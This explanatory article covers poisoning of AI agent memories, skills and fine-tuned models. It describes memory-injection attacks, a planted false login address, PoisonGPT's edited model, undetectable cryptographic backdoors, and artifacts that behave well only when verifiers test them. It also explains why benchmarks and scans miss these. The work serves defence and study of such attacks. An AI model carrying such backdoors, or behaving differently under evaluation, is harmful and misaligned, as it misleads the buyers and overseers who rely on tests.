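# Data poisoning of agent memory and knowledge stores: how poisoned artifacts pass quality checks

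## How an AI system takes in learned knowledge, and what a quality check can see

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of material that an AI system learns from or consults. The practice predates language models. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. In both cases, the attackers corrupted the examples that the software learned from.

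Language models have added further ways for learned knowledge to enter an AI system. A language model produces text in response to an input, and developers increasingly run one as an agent, which carries out a task over several steps using tools such as a browser or a file system. An agent that starts every task from nothing repeats its old mistakes, so developers let agents keep what they have learned and pass it on. Any reusable product of that learning is a learned artifact, and a person who corrupts one can influence agents they have never interacted with.

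### The forms of learned artifact

Three common forms of learned knowledge are text. A memory record is a short entry, such as a user's preference or a note on how a task went, that an agent writes in one session and consults in later ones. These entries make up the agent's memory store. A document is longer and is stored in a knowledge base, a collection from which a system fetches passages to answer a question. A skill is a reusable file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. Public registries already distribute skills, and researchers have proposed markets for memories.

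The other two forms, fine-tuned models and adapters, consist of numbers. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numerical values set during training. Further training on a narrower set of examples produces a fine-tuned model, which is a complete new set of weights. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes what a base model does without altering the base model's own weights.

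*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) similarly separates memory stored as text from memory stored in a model's parameters, and adds a third class for a model's internal states. The division matters for inspection because a buyer can open a skill and read it but can't read an adapter the same way. NIST considers ordinary vulnerability scanning insufficient for finding what an attacker has trained into a model.

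Artifacts also differ in how directly they affect an agent's behavior. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish factual memory, experience memory (past actions and their outcomes) and procedural memory (instructions for carrying out tasks). They regard procedural memory as the higher-impact target because an agent executes procedures but only takes facts into account.

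### From a written record to an action

For example, a user might ask an AI office assistant to summarize a guide to the company network. The guide gives an address where staff should log in again after losing their connection. The assistant selects this information to keep and writes a record of it.

Hu and colleagues describe what happens to such a record in terms of three operations. Formation turns the raw material of a session into candidate memories. Evolution fits the candidates into the existing store: it merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards entries of little use. Retrieval then selects stored content that bears on the current task and places it in the model's input. The agent's next action is

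a = π(o, m, Q)

where π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), o is what it currently observes, m is the retrieved memory and Q is the task. The formula has no separate term for where m came from. Unless a designer adds the origin to the record itself, a fact from the user and a fact from a stranger's web page enter the choice in the same way.

Some weeks later, another user reports a lost connection. Retrieval returns the stored record because it resembles the request, and the agent sends the user to the address or logs in there itself. Memory is working as intended if the guide was genuine, but if an attacker wrote it, the same steps deliver the user's password to the attacker. Dash and colleagues use a false network policy of this kind as an example of poisoning that contains no command.

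They also identify four ways the writing step can begin. The agent may receive an explicit instruction to remember something. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, may direct it to save whatever seems relevant. The agent may also compress a long session into a summary when it runs out of room, or turn a completed task into a procedure. Typically, the agent's decision to write is carried out without any validation. The reading step varies more. The agent system HERMES loads its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a bad record is present even when it is irrelevant to the task. Another system, OpenClaw, retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool.

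Skill formation, in which an agent distills past tasks into a skill, adds a step of generalization. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an analyzer examines records of tasks that ended in verified success, and an extractor writes the lasting skill from the analysis. SkillOpt, the system studied in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), instead runs training tasks, scores the results against reference answers, has a model propose edits to the skill file, ranks the edits and applies the best to a candidate skill. The candidate replaces the current skill only if it scores higher on a separate set of validation tasks, a rule known as a validation gate. In both designs, the agent that later loads the skill receives a general rule without the episodes behind it. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as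 allowing "untrusted experience to become trusted instruction".

### What a supplier of bad knowledge may want

The least ambitious aim is to be paid for something useless. Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, an economic analysis of personalized AI memory, point out that a memory can be authentic and expensive to produce and still be worthless to its buyer. They define its value relative to a use:

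value = (loss without the memory − loss with it) / (loss without the memory − loss under full knowledge)

Zero means the buyer decides no better than before, and one means the buyer decides as well as if the relevant facts were fully known. A record of someone's travel habits might be close to one for an agent that books flights and close to zero for an agent that writes software. Two buyers can therefore rank the same two memories in opposite orders, and then no single quality score is right for both. The scale stops at zero because it assumes the buyer makes the best possible use of the information. A system that simply follows what it retrieves can do worse than it would with no memory.

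A second possible aim is to make the buyer worse off. NIST classes general degradation of a system as an availability attack, and notes that such poisoning is usually detectable because it causes a large drop in standard performance metrics. A rival or a vandal might want this result, but could not expect it to stay hidden for long.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. The payload is the output or action the attacker wants. In the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen category. With language models, the trigger is often a word or phrase. NIST cites research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived fine-tuning and additional safety training, so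 a buyer cannot count on removing one by adapting the model to their own work.

### Points of access

Someone who supplies the finished artifact has the most control, since they choose every word of the skill or every weight of the adapter, but the buyer at least knows which object to inspect.

Other attackers supply only the data from which the victim's own system produces the artifact. The attacker in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* contributes tasks and reference answers to the training set but never edits the skill. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker also contributes some of the validation tasks used to select the skill.

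An attacker in the weakest position can only talk to the agent or leave content where the agent will read it. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) sorts earlier attacks by the attacker's access: AgentPoison writes directly into a memory store or knowledge base, MINJA uses queries alone to induce the agent to create bad records, and MemoryGraft relies on outside content that the agent takes in through its normal memory-writing process.

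Which protections are relevant depends on the attacker's access. Torra and Bras-Amorós (2026), in *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems*, recommend hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the content changes, and digital signatures, which establish who supplied an item. These work well against an intruder who alters stored records, but much less well against an attacker who talks to the agent, because the agent then writes the false record itself and signs it with a valid signature.

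### Two measures of a backdoor

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean utility is performance on ordinary inputs that contain no trigger. Attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the attacker achieves their aim. Torra and Bras-Amorós state the pair formally, following the work on AgentPoison. Over a random sample of queries, the attacker wants to maximize both

- the probability of the malicious action when the query includes the trigger, and
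- the probability of the normal action when it does not.

The attacker needs the backdoor's trigger to work often, because one that seldom works is of little use. The artifact must also perform well on ordinary tasks, because otherwise it will fail its tests or its users will soon discard it, along with the backdoor.

Published attack success rates may not be comparable, because each study sets its own definition of success. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the malicious instruction is in memory, and separately report how often a stored instruction changes behavior in a later session. For one class of attack on OpenClaw, 67.89% of attempts stored the instruction, and 13.79% of stored instructions changed later behavior. Together, these rates imply that roughly 9% of attempts changed later behavior, which is the success rate a study counting only those changes would have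 reported.

### Four common checks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the results. The tester runs the agent with the artifact in place and records the share of tasks it gets right. This works well against blunt sabotage. It also exposes a worthless artifact if the tasks resemble the buyer's own. A benchmark is nearly useless by itself against a backdoor, because without the trigger it measures clean utility, which the attacker has taken care to keep high.

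A content scan judges an artifact by its text, without running it. It may search a script for suspicious strings or calls, or use a small classifier trained to recognize hidden commands. Dash and colleagues tested several existing defenses on poisoned memory inputs, which they divided into overt cases, with recognizable commands or conspicuous repetition, and plausible cases, which read like ordinary facts or past experience. One classifier, PIGuard, detected 51.67% of the overt cases and 18.34% of the plausible ones. Retraining it on memory-poisoning data raised detection of plausible cases to 46.66%, but detection of overt cases fell slightly and false alarms rose from 0.33% to 5.33% of harmless inputs.

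Review by a language model goes further because the model can respond to a passage's meaning as well as its surface features. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as the reviewer, did best in the same comparison. It detected 84.44% of overt cases and 42.50% of plausible ones, and falsely flagged 1.00% of harmless inputs. Plausible cases are harder to detect because a false login address can appear in a sentence otherwise identical to one with the true address, and a reviewer that sees only the sentence cannot tell which address is real.

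Even with the low false-alarm rate, most alarms are false when poison is rare. Suppose that one record in 1,000 is poisoned, always in the plausible way. Among 100,000 records, the reviewer would catch about 42 of the 100 poisoned ones and also flag about 999 clean ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

Reputation signals, such as install counts, ratings and the publisher's standing, don't involve examining the artifact. An install count may be indirect evidence of quality if dissatisfied users complain or leave. But users who never encounter the trigger have nothing to complain about, a publisher may be able to inflate the count, and installs of an earlier version are weak evidence about the latest update.

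### The arithmetic of missed faults

Suppose a fault appears on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the fault appears on one input in 1,000 and the tester runs 200 tests, the probability that every test misses it is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

| Fault appears on | All 200 tests miss it | All 1,000 tests miss it | All 3,000 tests miss it |
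|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 13% | under 0.01% | practically never |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

By the same formula, 200 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, the value of p at which (1 − p)²⁰⁰ equals 5%. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could still fail up to about 150 times daily. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Testing on that scale costs money, and in a market the seller may also resist it because, as Chen, Qin and Lin observe, a buyer who evaluates a memory before paying learns part of what they would be paying for.

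All of this assumes that the test inputs and the later inputs come from the same population. That assumption holds for a rare fault, which enough tests will eventually find, but not for a secret trigger. If the trigger is an odd phrase that ordinary requests never contain, the chance that a random test includes it is effectively zero, and (1 − p)ⁿ stays near one however large n becomes. An attacker can deliberately put the phrase into a request, and the probability of failure on that request is the attack success rate, which may be close to 100%. The 1.5% bound therefore remains correct for ordinary requests but does not apply to the attacker's.

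The tester also cannot try every phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion ordered three-word sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 per second would take more than thirty years.

Relying on a secret trigger limits the attacker. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. A supplier who cannot reach the buyer's agent after selling an artifact must choose a trigger that other people will supply unprompted, perhaps a product name or a routine type of request. Such a trigger appears in ordinary work at some measurable rate, so a tester who samples the buyer's real requests may encounter it.

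## Markets for agent memory and fine-tuned models

Several research groups have proposed markets where people would buy and sell what their AI agents have learned. A buyer would have to judge a stranger's artifact before paying for it, usually without seeing all of it, and the seller gains whenever the buyer overrates it. Most of the dishonest sellers in this section only want payment for something of little use, but a check that they can fool also offers little protection against someone who wants to do harm.

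### Released software and proposed markets

*MIRIX* (Wang and Chen, 2025) describes a memory system for AI assistants and a plan for trading what it collects. Wang and Chen released the system as an application that captures the user's screen every 1.5 seconds, discards near-identical images and, after every 20 distinct screenshots, extracts information into six kinds of memory. One kind holds step-by-step workflows, and another is a vault for sensitive items such as login credentials.

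The Agent Memory Marketplace, by contrast, is a proposal for a future market. Wang and Chen imagine people selling each other productivity tricks, specialized workflows and life advice. Experts would pool their knowledge of finance or pet care, and fans would subscribe to a digital replica of a celebrity built from the celebrity's memories. The plan has three layers: agents that gather memories, privacy controls with encrypted storage, and the exchange itself. None of the layers checks whether a memory is accurate or useful.

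Pan, Huang and Yang's *Memory as Asset* (2026), which they label an early draft, proposes a decentralized network for exchanging memories that individuals own. The design includes a filter that keeps beneficial knowledge and removes harmful knowledge, which assumes that a system can tell the two apart. They also describe EvoMap, an existing project through which agents pass knowledge to one another without selling it. They object that EvoMap assumes agents will contribute their memories automatically, which weakens the owners' control.

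*Infrastructure for Valuable, Tradable, and Verifiable Agent Memory* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the proposal that deals most directly with a buyer's doubts. When an agent explores a problem, its owner pays a model provider for every token (a short unit of text) that the model reads or writes. Li and colleagues argue that owners could resell the resulting memories if buyers could verify that a memory is authentic, that real effort went into it, and that it came from a compatible execution context (roughly, the technical setting in which the agent ran). They propose ClawGang, which ties each memory to a verifiable record of the computation that produced it, and MeowTrade, which lists, transfers and governs the certified memories.

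It is unclear how much of this is in operation. Li and colleagues present both components as proposals, while Chen and colleagues call them "working infrastructure" in *Beyond Provenance*.

### Verified effort and value to the buyer

A certificate could accurately show that an agent spent $200 on model calls comparing suppliers of a machine part. The agent's memory of that comparison would still be worthless to a buyer who doesn't need the part, and perhaps to everyone if the suppliers have since closed.

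Chen and colleagues formalize this objection. They assume that every record of origin is perfect and that everyone in the market is fully informed, then work out which problems remain. Even under those assumptions, a certificate of origin does not establish that the memory represents its subject faithfully, that it suits the buyer's task and host model (the language model that will load it), or that the subject authorized the sale. An accurate memory may also harm the person it describes.

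Proof of effort has some use because it sets a minimum cost for each memory, which makes forging many histories more expensive. But an attacker willing to pay that cost could still meet the requirement by running a real agent on web pages they have corrupted. The certificate for the resulting false memories would be correct in every detail.

A memory's value also falls over time, even while its certificate of origin stays valid. In Chen and colleagues' model, a person's preferences drift, and a fraction ρ of them carries over from each period to the next. After k periods, the part of a memory's value that depends on those preferences is multiplied by ρ²ᵏ. If ρ is 0.85, about 72% of that part remains after one period and about 20% after five. The loss also depends on what the buyer needs. In a simulated market with the same ρ, a memory lost 3.2% of its value in one period for a buyer who needed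 only widely shared facts, and 27.8% for a buyer who needed only personal ones.

People can also change their behavior when they know that a platform is recording and selling it. If their compensation doesn't make up for the harm of exposure, they have a reason to mislead the system, and that reason grows stronger as more buyers use their memories. In this model, the memories for sale become less reliable as a market without compensation grows. Even perfect records of origin don't prevent this, because they would correctly show the source of a memory even if the behavior it records was misleading.

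Even a badge confirming the subject's consent can mislead a buyer about quality. With a flat payment per use, people whose memories reveal the most about them have the most to lose and are the least likely to sell, so memories with the badge are less accurate on average. Chen and colleagues simulated these decisions and found correlations between accuracy and consent of −0.45 to −0.24. When the payment rose with quality, the correlation stayed within 0.03 of zero. They built the decision rule into the simulation, so these figures illustrate the argument but don't test it.

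They conclude that a marketplace should issue separate credentials for origin, performance and permission, and should never combine them into a single trust score. A memory that performs badly could still get a high combined score if its paperwork were excellent.

### Hidden quality

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that buyers know a memory's quality, so the seller knows it but the buyer knows only the range of quality on offer. Economists call the result adverse selection, and the classic account is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars.

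For example, suppose five memories are worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 to a buyer. Each seller wants at least 70% of their memory's value, because a better memory cost more to make or earns more if its owner keeps it private. Buyers can't tell the five apart, so they offer the average, $60. The owner of the best memory wants $70 and leaves. The average of the other four is $50, but the owner of the $80 memory wants $56 and leaves too. The average drops to $40, and the next seller, who wants $42, leaves. Only the two worst memories remain for sale, at $30 each, although all five sales could have benefited both sides.

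Adding a single worthless memory makes the outcome much worse. If a sixth seller offers a memory that is worth nothing and cost nothing, the opening average is $50, and the two sellers with the best memories leave at once. The average then falls to $30, $20 and $10, and another seller leaves at each step, until only the worthless memory is on offer.

Certification can stop this process if it gives buyers information about performance. Chen and colleagues argue that a useful certificate must name the buyer, the task and the host model, because a memory's quality depends on all three. Such a certificate is much more expensive than a certificate of origin, which needs only one test. A memory offered for ten kinds of task and five host models could need 50.

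The certifier's incentives may also be a problem. Chen and colleagues draw on earlier economic work showing that a certifier without competitors gains by revealing less than it knows, for instance by reporting "passed" instead of a detailed result. For memories, the lost detail would be which uses a memory is good for.

### Inspection before purchase

The buyer could examine the memory before purchase instead of relying on a certificate, but someone who has read a workflow can follow it without paying. A seller who expects this will refuse to show anything valuable before the sale.

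Chen and colleagues find that this problem is worse when a memory's usefulness is harder to separate from the person it describes. They define an index, from zero to one, as the share of the buyer's value that nobody can obtain without exposing that person. When the index is low, the seller can release a blurred sample that is nearly as informative to a buyer as the original but reveals little about the person. When it is high, any sample good enough to show whether the memory fits the buyer's needs also reveals something about its subject.

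For the second kind of memory, they recommend a query sandbox. The buyer submits tasks to a controlled system loaded with the memory and receives the performance results, but not the memory itself. They also suggest that buyers purchase a limited license instead of a copy. The license would specify the permitted uses, host models and duration, and cap the number of calls.

A sandbox protects the seller's information but makes the buyer less secure, because the buyer can still run a benchmark but can no longer scan the text or have another model review it. The sandbox's operator could run those checks for the buyer, who would then have to trust the operator's scan as well as its benchmark scores.

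### Ways to misstate performance

The simplest way to get a high score for a poor artifact is to run the test many times and report the best result. Suppose an agent solves half of a large class of tasks, and a seller offers a skill that has no effect on its performance. On a test of 100 tasks, the agent's score averages 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, like the share of heads in 100 coin tosses. The best of 20 independent attempts averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about 59% (50 + 1.87 × 5).

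A buyer who sees only the 59% score would be impressed. A useless skill has only about a 4% chance of scoring that high in one attempt, but about a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 20. The seller could make those 20 attempts by retesting one skill, or by writing 20 different useless skills and listing the one that scores highest.

Larger tests reduce the effect but don't remove it. With 1,000 tasks, the expected best score from 20 attempts falls to about 53%. Retesting the winner on new tasks works better, because its expected score returns to 50%. A certifier could also require sellers to declare every attempt in advance, but this works only if the certifier controls access to the test.

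Companies have had the same opportunity on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, and withhold the scores they didn't want to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Those versions were serious models, but testing more of them still raises the best score a company can expect.

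A seller who knows the certifier's test tasks can pass without luck, by putting the answers in a memory or training an adapter on them. The resulting score is genuine but is not evidence of performance on other tasks. Keeping the tests secret prevents this, but secrecy is harder to maintain if the certifier reuses them for many sellers who can share what they learn.

Some artifacts could also behave well only when the verifier tests them. Test requests may differ from ordinary ones in wording, format or the account that sends them, and a seller can use such a difference as a trigger for good behavior, whereas the trigger in a usual backdoor causes bad behavior.

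The last method is to choose a host model that makes the artifact look good. A score depends on both the artifact and the host, and a strong host may do well with almost any artifact. If an agent scores 80% alone and 81% with a purchased skill, an advertisement for "81% accuracy" is true, but the skill added only one percentage point. The same skill might lower a smaller model's score. Buyers need to know how much the artifact changes the score of their own host, which is one reason Chen and colleagues want the certificate to name the host.

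### Payment for accurate claims

In *LLM eBay*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make honest claims more profitable than false ones in a market for fine-tuned models. Buyers in this market judge models by their writing style. A company that wants a model to write like its staff can train less by starting with one that already writes similarly. Earlier research they cite found that a close match reduced training by up to 83%.

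An embedding model turns a body of text into a list of numbers, here called a style vector, and similar styles get vectors that are close together. Shen and colleagues assume that the cost of adapting a model is proportional to the squared distance between its style vector and the buyer's. To test this, they fine-tuned three small models from starting points at different distances. The squared distance accounted for at least 91% of the variation in the number of training steps.

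Sellers train their models on private data, so only they know the true style at first. Each seller reports a style vector and has a reason to shift it toward whatever many buyers want. The platform checks the report by running the model on hidden prompts and computing a style vector from its answers. This measurement is noisy because the prompts are limited in number and the model's answers vary. The platform then shows buyers the midpoint between the seller's claim and the measurement, and for each sale it pays the seller

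payment = p + s · p · max(2 c·y − |c|², −δ)

Here p is the posted price, s is a scale that sets how much the score matters, c is the claimed style and y is the measured style. The floor, −δ, limits how far a bad score can reduce the payment. If the measurement is correct on average, the expected score before the floor applies is

|v|² − |c − v|²

where v is the true style. The score is highest when the claim equals the truth, and a false claim loses an amount equal to its squared distance from the truth. This is a quadratic scoring rule, a type of formula that also rewards honest forecasts.

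Suppose a model has true style (1, 0), a price of $10, a scale of 0.6 and a cost to the seller of $5 per sale, and there is no measurement noise. An honest claim scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the seller receives 10 + 6 = $16 and keeps $11 after costs. If the seller instead claims the style (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, the payment is $11.20, and the seller keeps $6.20. Lying loses the seller $4.80 per sale, so it increases total profit only if it raises sales by more than about 77% (11 / 6.20 ≈ 1.77).

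That condition is a simple case of the main theorem in *LLM eBay*, which states that honesty is the seller's best choice exactly when no false claim would attract enough extra business to outweigh the loss in score. The paper explicitly calls truthfulness conditional. Whether an increase of 77% is plausible depends on the buyers. Suppose many of them want exactly the style (0.6, 0.8). The honest listing is at a squared distance of 0.8 from that style. The lie moves the published midpoint to (0.8, 0.4), at a squared distance of 0.2, so the model appears to need a quarter of the adaptation it really needs. In a crowded market, that could easily increase sales by more than 77%.

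The seller's claim can attract buyers only because the platform publishes the midpoint of the claim and the measurement. If buyers saw the measurement alone, lying would gain the seller nothing. However, when the claim is honest, using the midpoint halves the measurement noise in the published figure, so the platform gets more precise listings from honest sellers but leaves dishonest ones some room to lie.

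The floor involves a similar compromise. With δ at 0.2, Shen and colleagues' default, no score can reduce the example's payment below $8.80. This protects an honest seller from an unlucky measurement, but the most extreme lie still earns $3.80 per sale and is worthwhile if it multiplies sales by about 2.9.

Shen and colleagues simulated a market with 50 sellers and 500 buyers in which 40% of the sellers misreported strategically. They compared several designs, including the three below, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Welfare is shown as a percentage of the welfare that buyers and sellers would achieve if buyers knew every true style.

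| Market design | Error in style claims | Share of ideal welfare | Sellers taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers trust the claims | 0.424 | 85.5% | 96.3% |
| Platform verifies, with flat payment | 0.147 | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| Platform verifies and scores claims (LLM eBay) | 0.015 | 96.3% | 100% |

Verification alone removed about two-thirds of the error, but it left more sellers with losses than simple trust did. Adding the score nearly eliminated the error and kept every seller in the market. Welfare improved less than accuracy, because buyers who trusted false claims already reached 85.5% of the ideal. These figures depend on an assumed relationship between style and training cost, since the simulation included no training.

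Shen and colleagues got a more modest result in their experiment with real models, which tested adapters for two base models on three buyers' tasks. Buyers who chose through LLM eBay needed 8.5% fewer training steps than buyers who relied on self-reported style (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 15.9%). The benefit is probably real, but it could be too small to matter to most buyers.

The more serious limitation is that the theorem explicitly excludes sellers who target the verifier or coordinate with each other. If the seller in the example could make the model write in the style (0.6, 0.8) whenever it received a verification prompt, the measurement would match the false claim. The score would rise to 1, and the seller would keep the full $11 per sale. The lie would also attract more buyers than before, because those who wanted that style would see a perfect match. The scheme therefore depends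 on keeping the verification prompts secret and indistinguishable from ordinary use.

It also checks only style. A model that writes in the promised style can still give false information or carry a backdoor in its weights.

### Payment for measured contribution

*FedMark-FM* (Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a market for organizations that improve a shared AI system without pooling their private data. Participants might contribute document collections, prompts, adapters or safety tests. The market estimates how much each artifact improves the system rather than asking sellers to describe the artifact's quality. A contract specifies what counts as improvement. Task quality, safety and robustness add to the total, while delay, loss of privacy and cost reduce it.

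The estimate starts from the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time in a random order, and record how much the system's total value U rises as each one joins. A contributor's credit is the average rise over all possible orders:

credit of i = average of [U(earlier contributors and i) − U(earlier contributors)]

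On its own, this rule rewards copying. Suppose a hospital's document collection raises U by 10, and another client submits an identical copy. Whichever joins first gets all 10, so each averages 5. If the copier registers the collection under four names, the five identical contributions average 2 each, so the copier collects 8 and the hospital gets 2. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore group similar contributions and reduce the payments for duplicates. They also penalize clients that split into several identities, poison an adapter or inflate costs.

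Computing the credit exactly would require building and testing the system with a huge number of combinations. The market samples some of them, trains a simpler model to predict the rest, and gives every estimate a margin of uncertainty. Payment depends on the low end of that range. If two adapters are each valued at 10, one give or take 1 and the other give or take 6, payment starts from 9 for the first and 4 for the second. High uncertainty can also trigger an audit, and the market uses hidden tests to evaluate safety data contributions. A ledger keeps the evidence behind each payment so that participants can dispute the payment later.

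LLM eBay's floor thus protects the seller from a noisy test, while FedMark-FM makes the seller bear the risk of poor measurement. A buyer worried about poisoning has reason to prefer FedMark-FM, since an artifact that is hard to evaluate earns little there. But that market may also underpay honest specialists, whose contributions are hard to measure because they matter only in rare cases. How much they lose depends on the width of the margins. Tran-Truong and colleagues report that their calibration method kept the lower bounds reliable with an average margin width of 0.0141, compared with 0.33 for a simpler method, and that the market retained rare specialists in tests with 200 to 1,000 clients.

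They also found that the accounting rule affects who gets paid. In a working system, document retrieval comes before the prompt, and the prompt before the adapter. When the market used only joining orders that followed this sequence, the overlap between the old and new sets of selected clients was 0.67. The accuracy of the resulting system hardly changed, with a difference of 0.004 ± 0.014. A contributor's measured value therefore depends partly on the market's accounting rule, even when the artifact and the tests stay the same.

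In the main test against sabotage, one kind of participant submitted material containing prompt injections, which are commands hidden in content that a model reads. Tran-Truong and colleagues excluded this attack from the data they used to develop the market. FedMark-FM selected none of the strategic participants, and the final system was 7.5 to 8.1 percentage points more accurate than systems built under three other payment rules. Those rules paid clients by volume, by the loss from removing each client, and by a standard version of the Shapley value.

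The gap in accuracy suggests that this poison lowered performance on the tasks the market measured, so the valuation could detect it. The supplier of a backdoored artifact would receive the same credit as an honest supplier unless a test happened to include the trigger or a separate audit found the backdoor.

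## A tampered model that scores like the original

Sellers in a market for fine-tuned models would advertise benchmark scores, but a tampered model can score as well as an untampered one. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin (2023) showed this with GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They edited the model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models.

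### The PoisonGPT demonstration

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the tampered model under the account name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real page, so the deception depended on users misreading or mistyping the name. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page warned visitors that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was only for research. Huynh and Hardouin asked readers to imagine a school that builds a history tutor on the model. Its students would receive the false answer among many correct ones.

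To find out whether a benchmark would expose the edit, they ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, which tests how well a model recognizes hateful statements. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.1%. ToxiGen doesn't test history, so this result is evidence only that the edit did little damage elsewhere, and one benchmark is weak evidence of that.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin publicly described the model as malicious. According to the AI Incident Database's account, Huynh told the reporter that the upload had little impact because the model was essentially the original apart from what it said about the moon landing. The two also had a product to promote, since their company, Mithril Security, was preparing AICert, a tool for proving which data and code produced a model.

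A user could have caught this fraud by comparing hashes, since the edited file's hash would not match that of EleutherAI's original. But this check helps only when a supplier claims to offer an unaltered copy. A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its base, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

### How an edit can change one fact

Huynh and Hardouin made the change with ROME, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues developed while studying where language models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022).

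A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention part that moves information between words and a feed-forward part that transforms the information at each word separately. Meng and colleagues scrambled the model's internal representation of the subject in each of 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points, mostly through the feed-forward part.

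They concluded that the feed-forward part works like a lookup table. A list of numbers representing the subject, the key k, goes in, and a list representing facts about that subject, the value, comes out. The table itself is a matrix of weights W, so the value is Wk. To give one subject's key k\* a new value v\*, ROME adds a correction to W. For any key k, the correction changes the output by

r · (v\* − Wk\*), where r = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

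Here C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and r measures how much k overlaps with the edited key. For the edited subject, r is 1 and the output becomes exactly v\*. For a subject with an overlap of 0.02, the output moves by 2% of the full change, which is probably too little to alter an answer. ROME uses the correction that produces the new value while disturbing the other stored pairs least.

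In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. The method changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so a model that now names Gagarin as the first man on the moon might still answer correctly when asked what Neil Armstrong is famous for.

### Why an average hides the change

Suppose a history benchmark has 10,000 questions, and one of them asks who first landed on the moon. If the original model scores 80.00%, the edited copy scores 79.99%. The standard error of each score is about 0.4 percentage points, 40 times the difference, so the score can fail to reveal the altered fact even though the benchmark tests it.

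A tester with both models could compare their answers question by question, and the changed answer would stand out if all the others were identical. But genuine fine-tuning changes many answers, and the tester would have to check each one. Most benchmarks also won't contain the question that would reveal the tampering, because nobody can list every fact an attacker might want to falsify.

PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked it about the moon landing would see the error.

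### A backdoor that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that testing the model will not reveal. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back, and the classifier passes. The company then charges applicants a fee to alter a few insignificant digits of the requested amount, which makes the classifier approve the loan.

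Write the classifier as h, with output 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The company holds a secret backdoor key. Given any application x, the key lets it quickly compute a nearly identical application x′ for which

h(x′) = −h(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible input.

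In the first version of the theorem, the bank can submit as many applications as it has time for and see the answers, but can't examine how the classifier works. The company builds a digital signature check into the classifier. In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign any message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The classifier treats most of each application as the message and the insignificant digits as a possible signature. An ordinary application almost never carries a valid signature, so it gets the normal answer. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants.

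With a 256-bit signature and one valid signature per application, a random guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. A cleverer search doesn't help, because finding an input that sets off the backdoor would amount to forging a signature. This has several consequences for the bank:

- Its accuracy tests are useless against the backdoor, since it cannot find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.
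- Catching a corrupt applicant gives it one working signature, but this doesn't help it construct another for a different application.
- Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that the usual training procedure (gradient descent) leaves it completely unchanged.

The proof assumes there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

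### A tester who can see the weights

Someone who inspects the signature-based classifier might recognize the signature check, even if they can't trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which covers far fewer models. For those models, a tester who sees all the weights and the training data still can't tell whether there is a backdoor.

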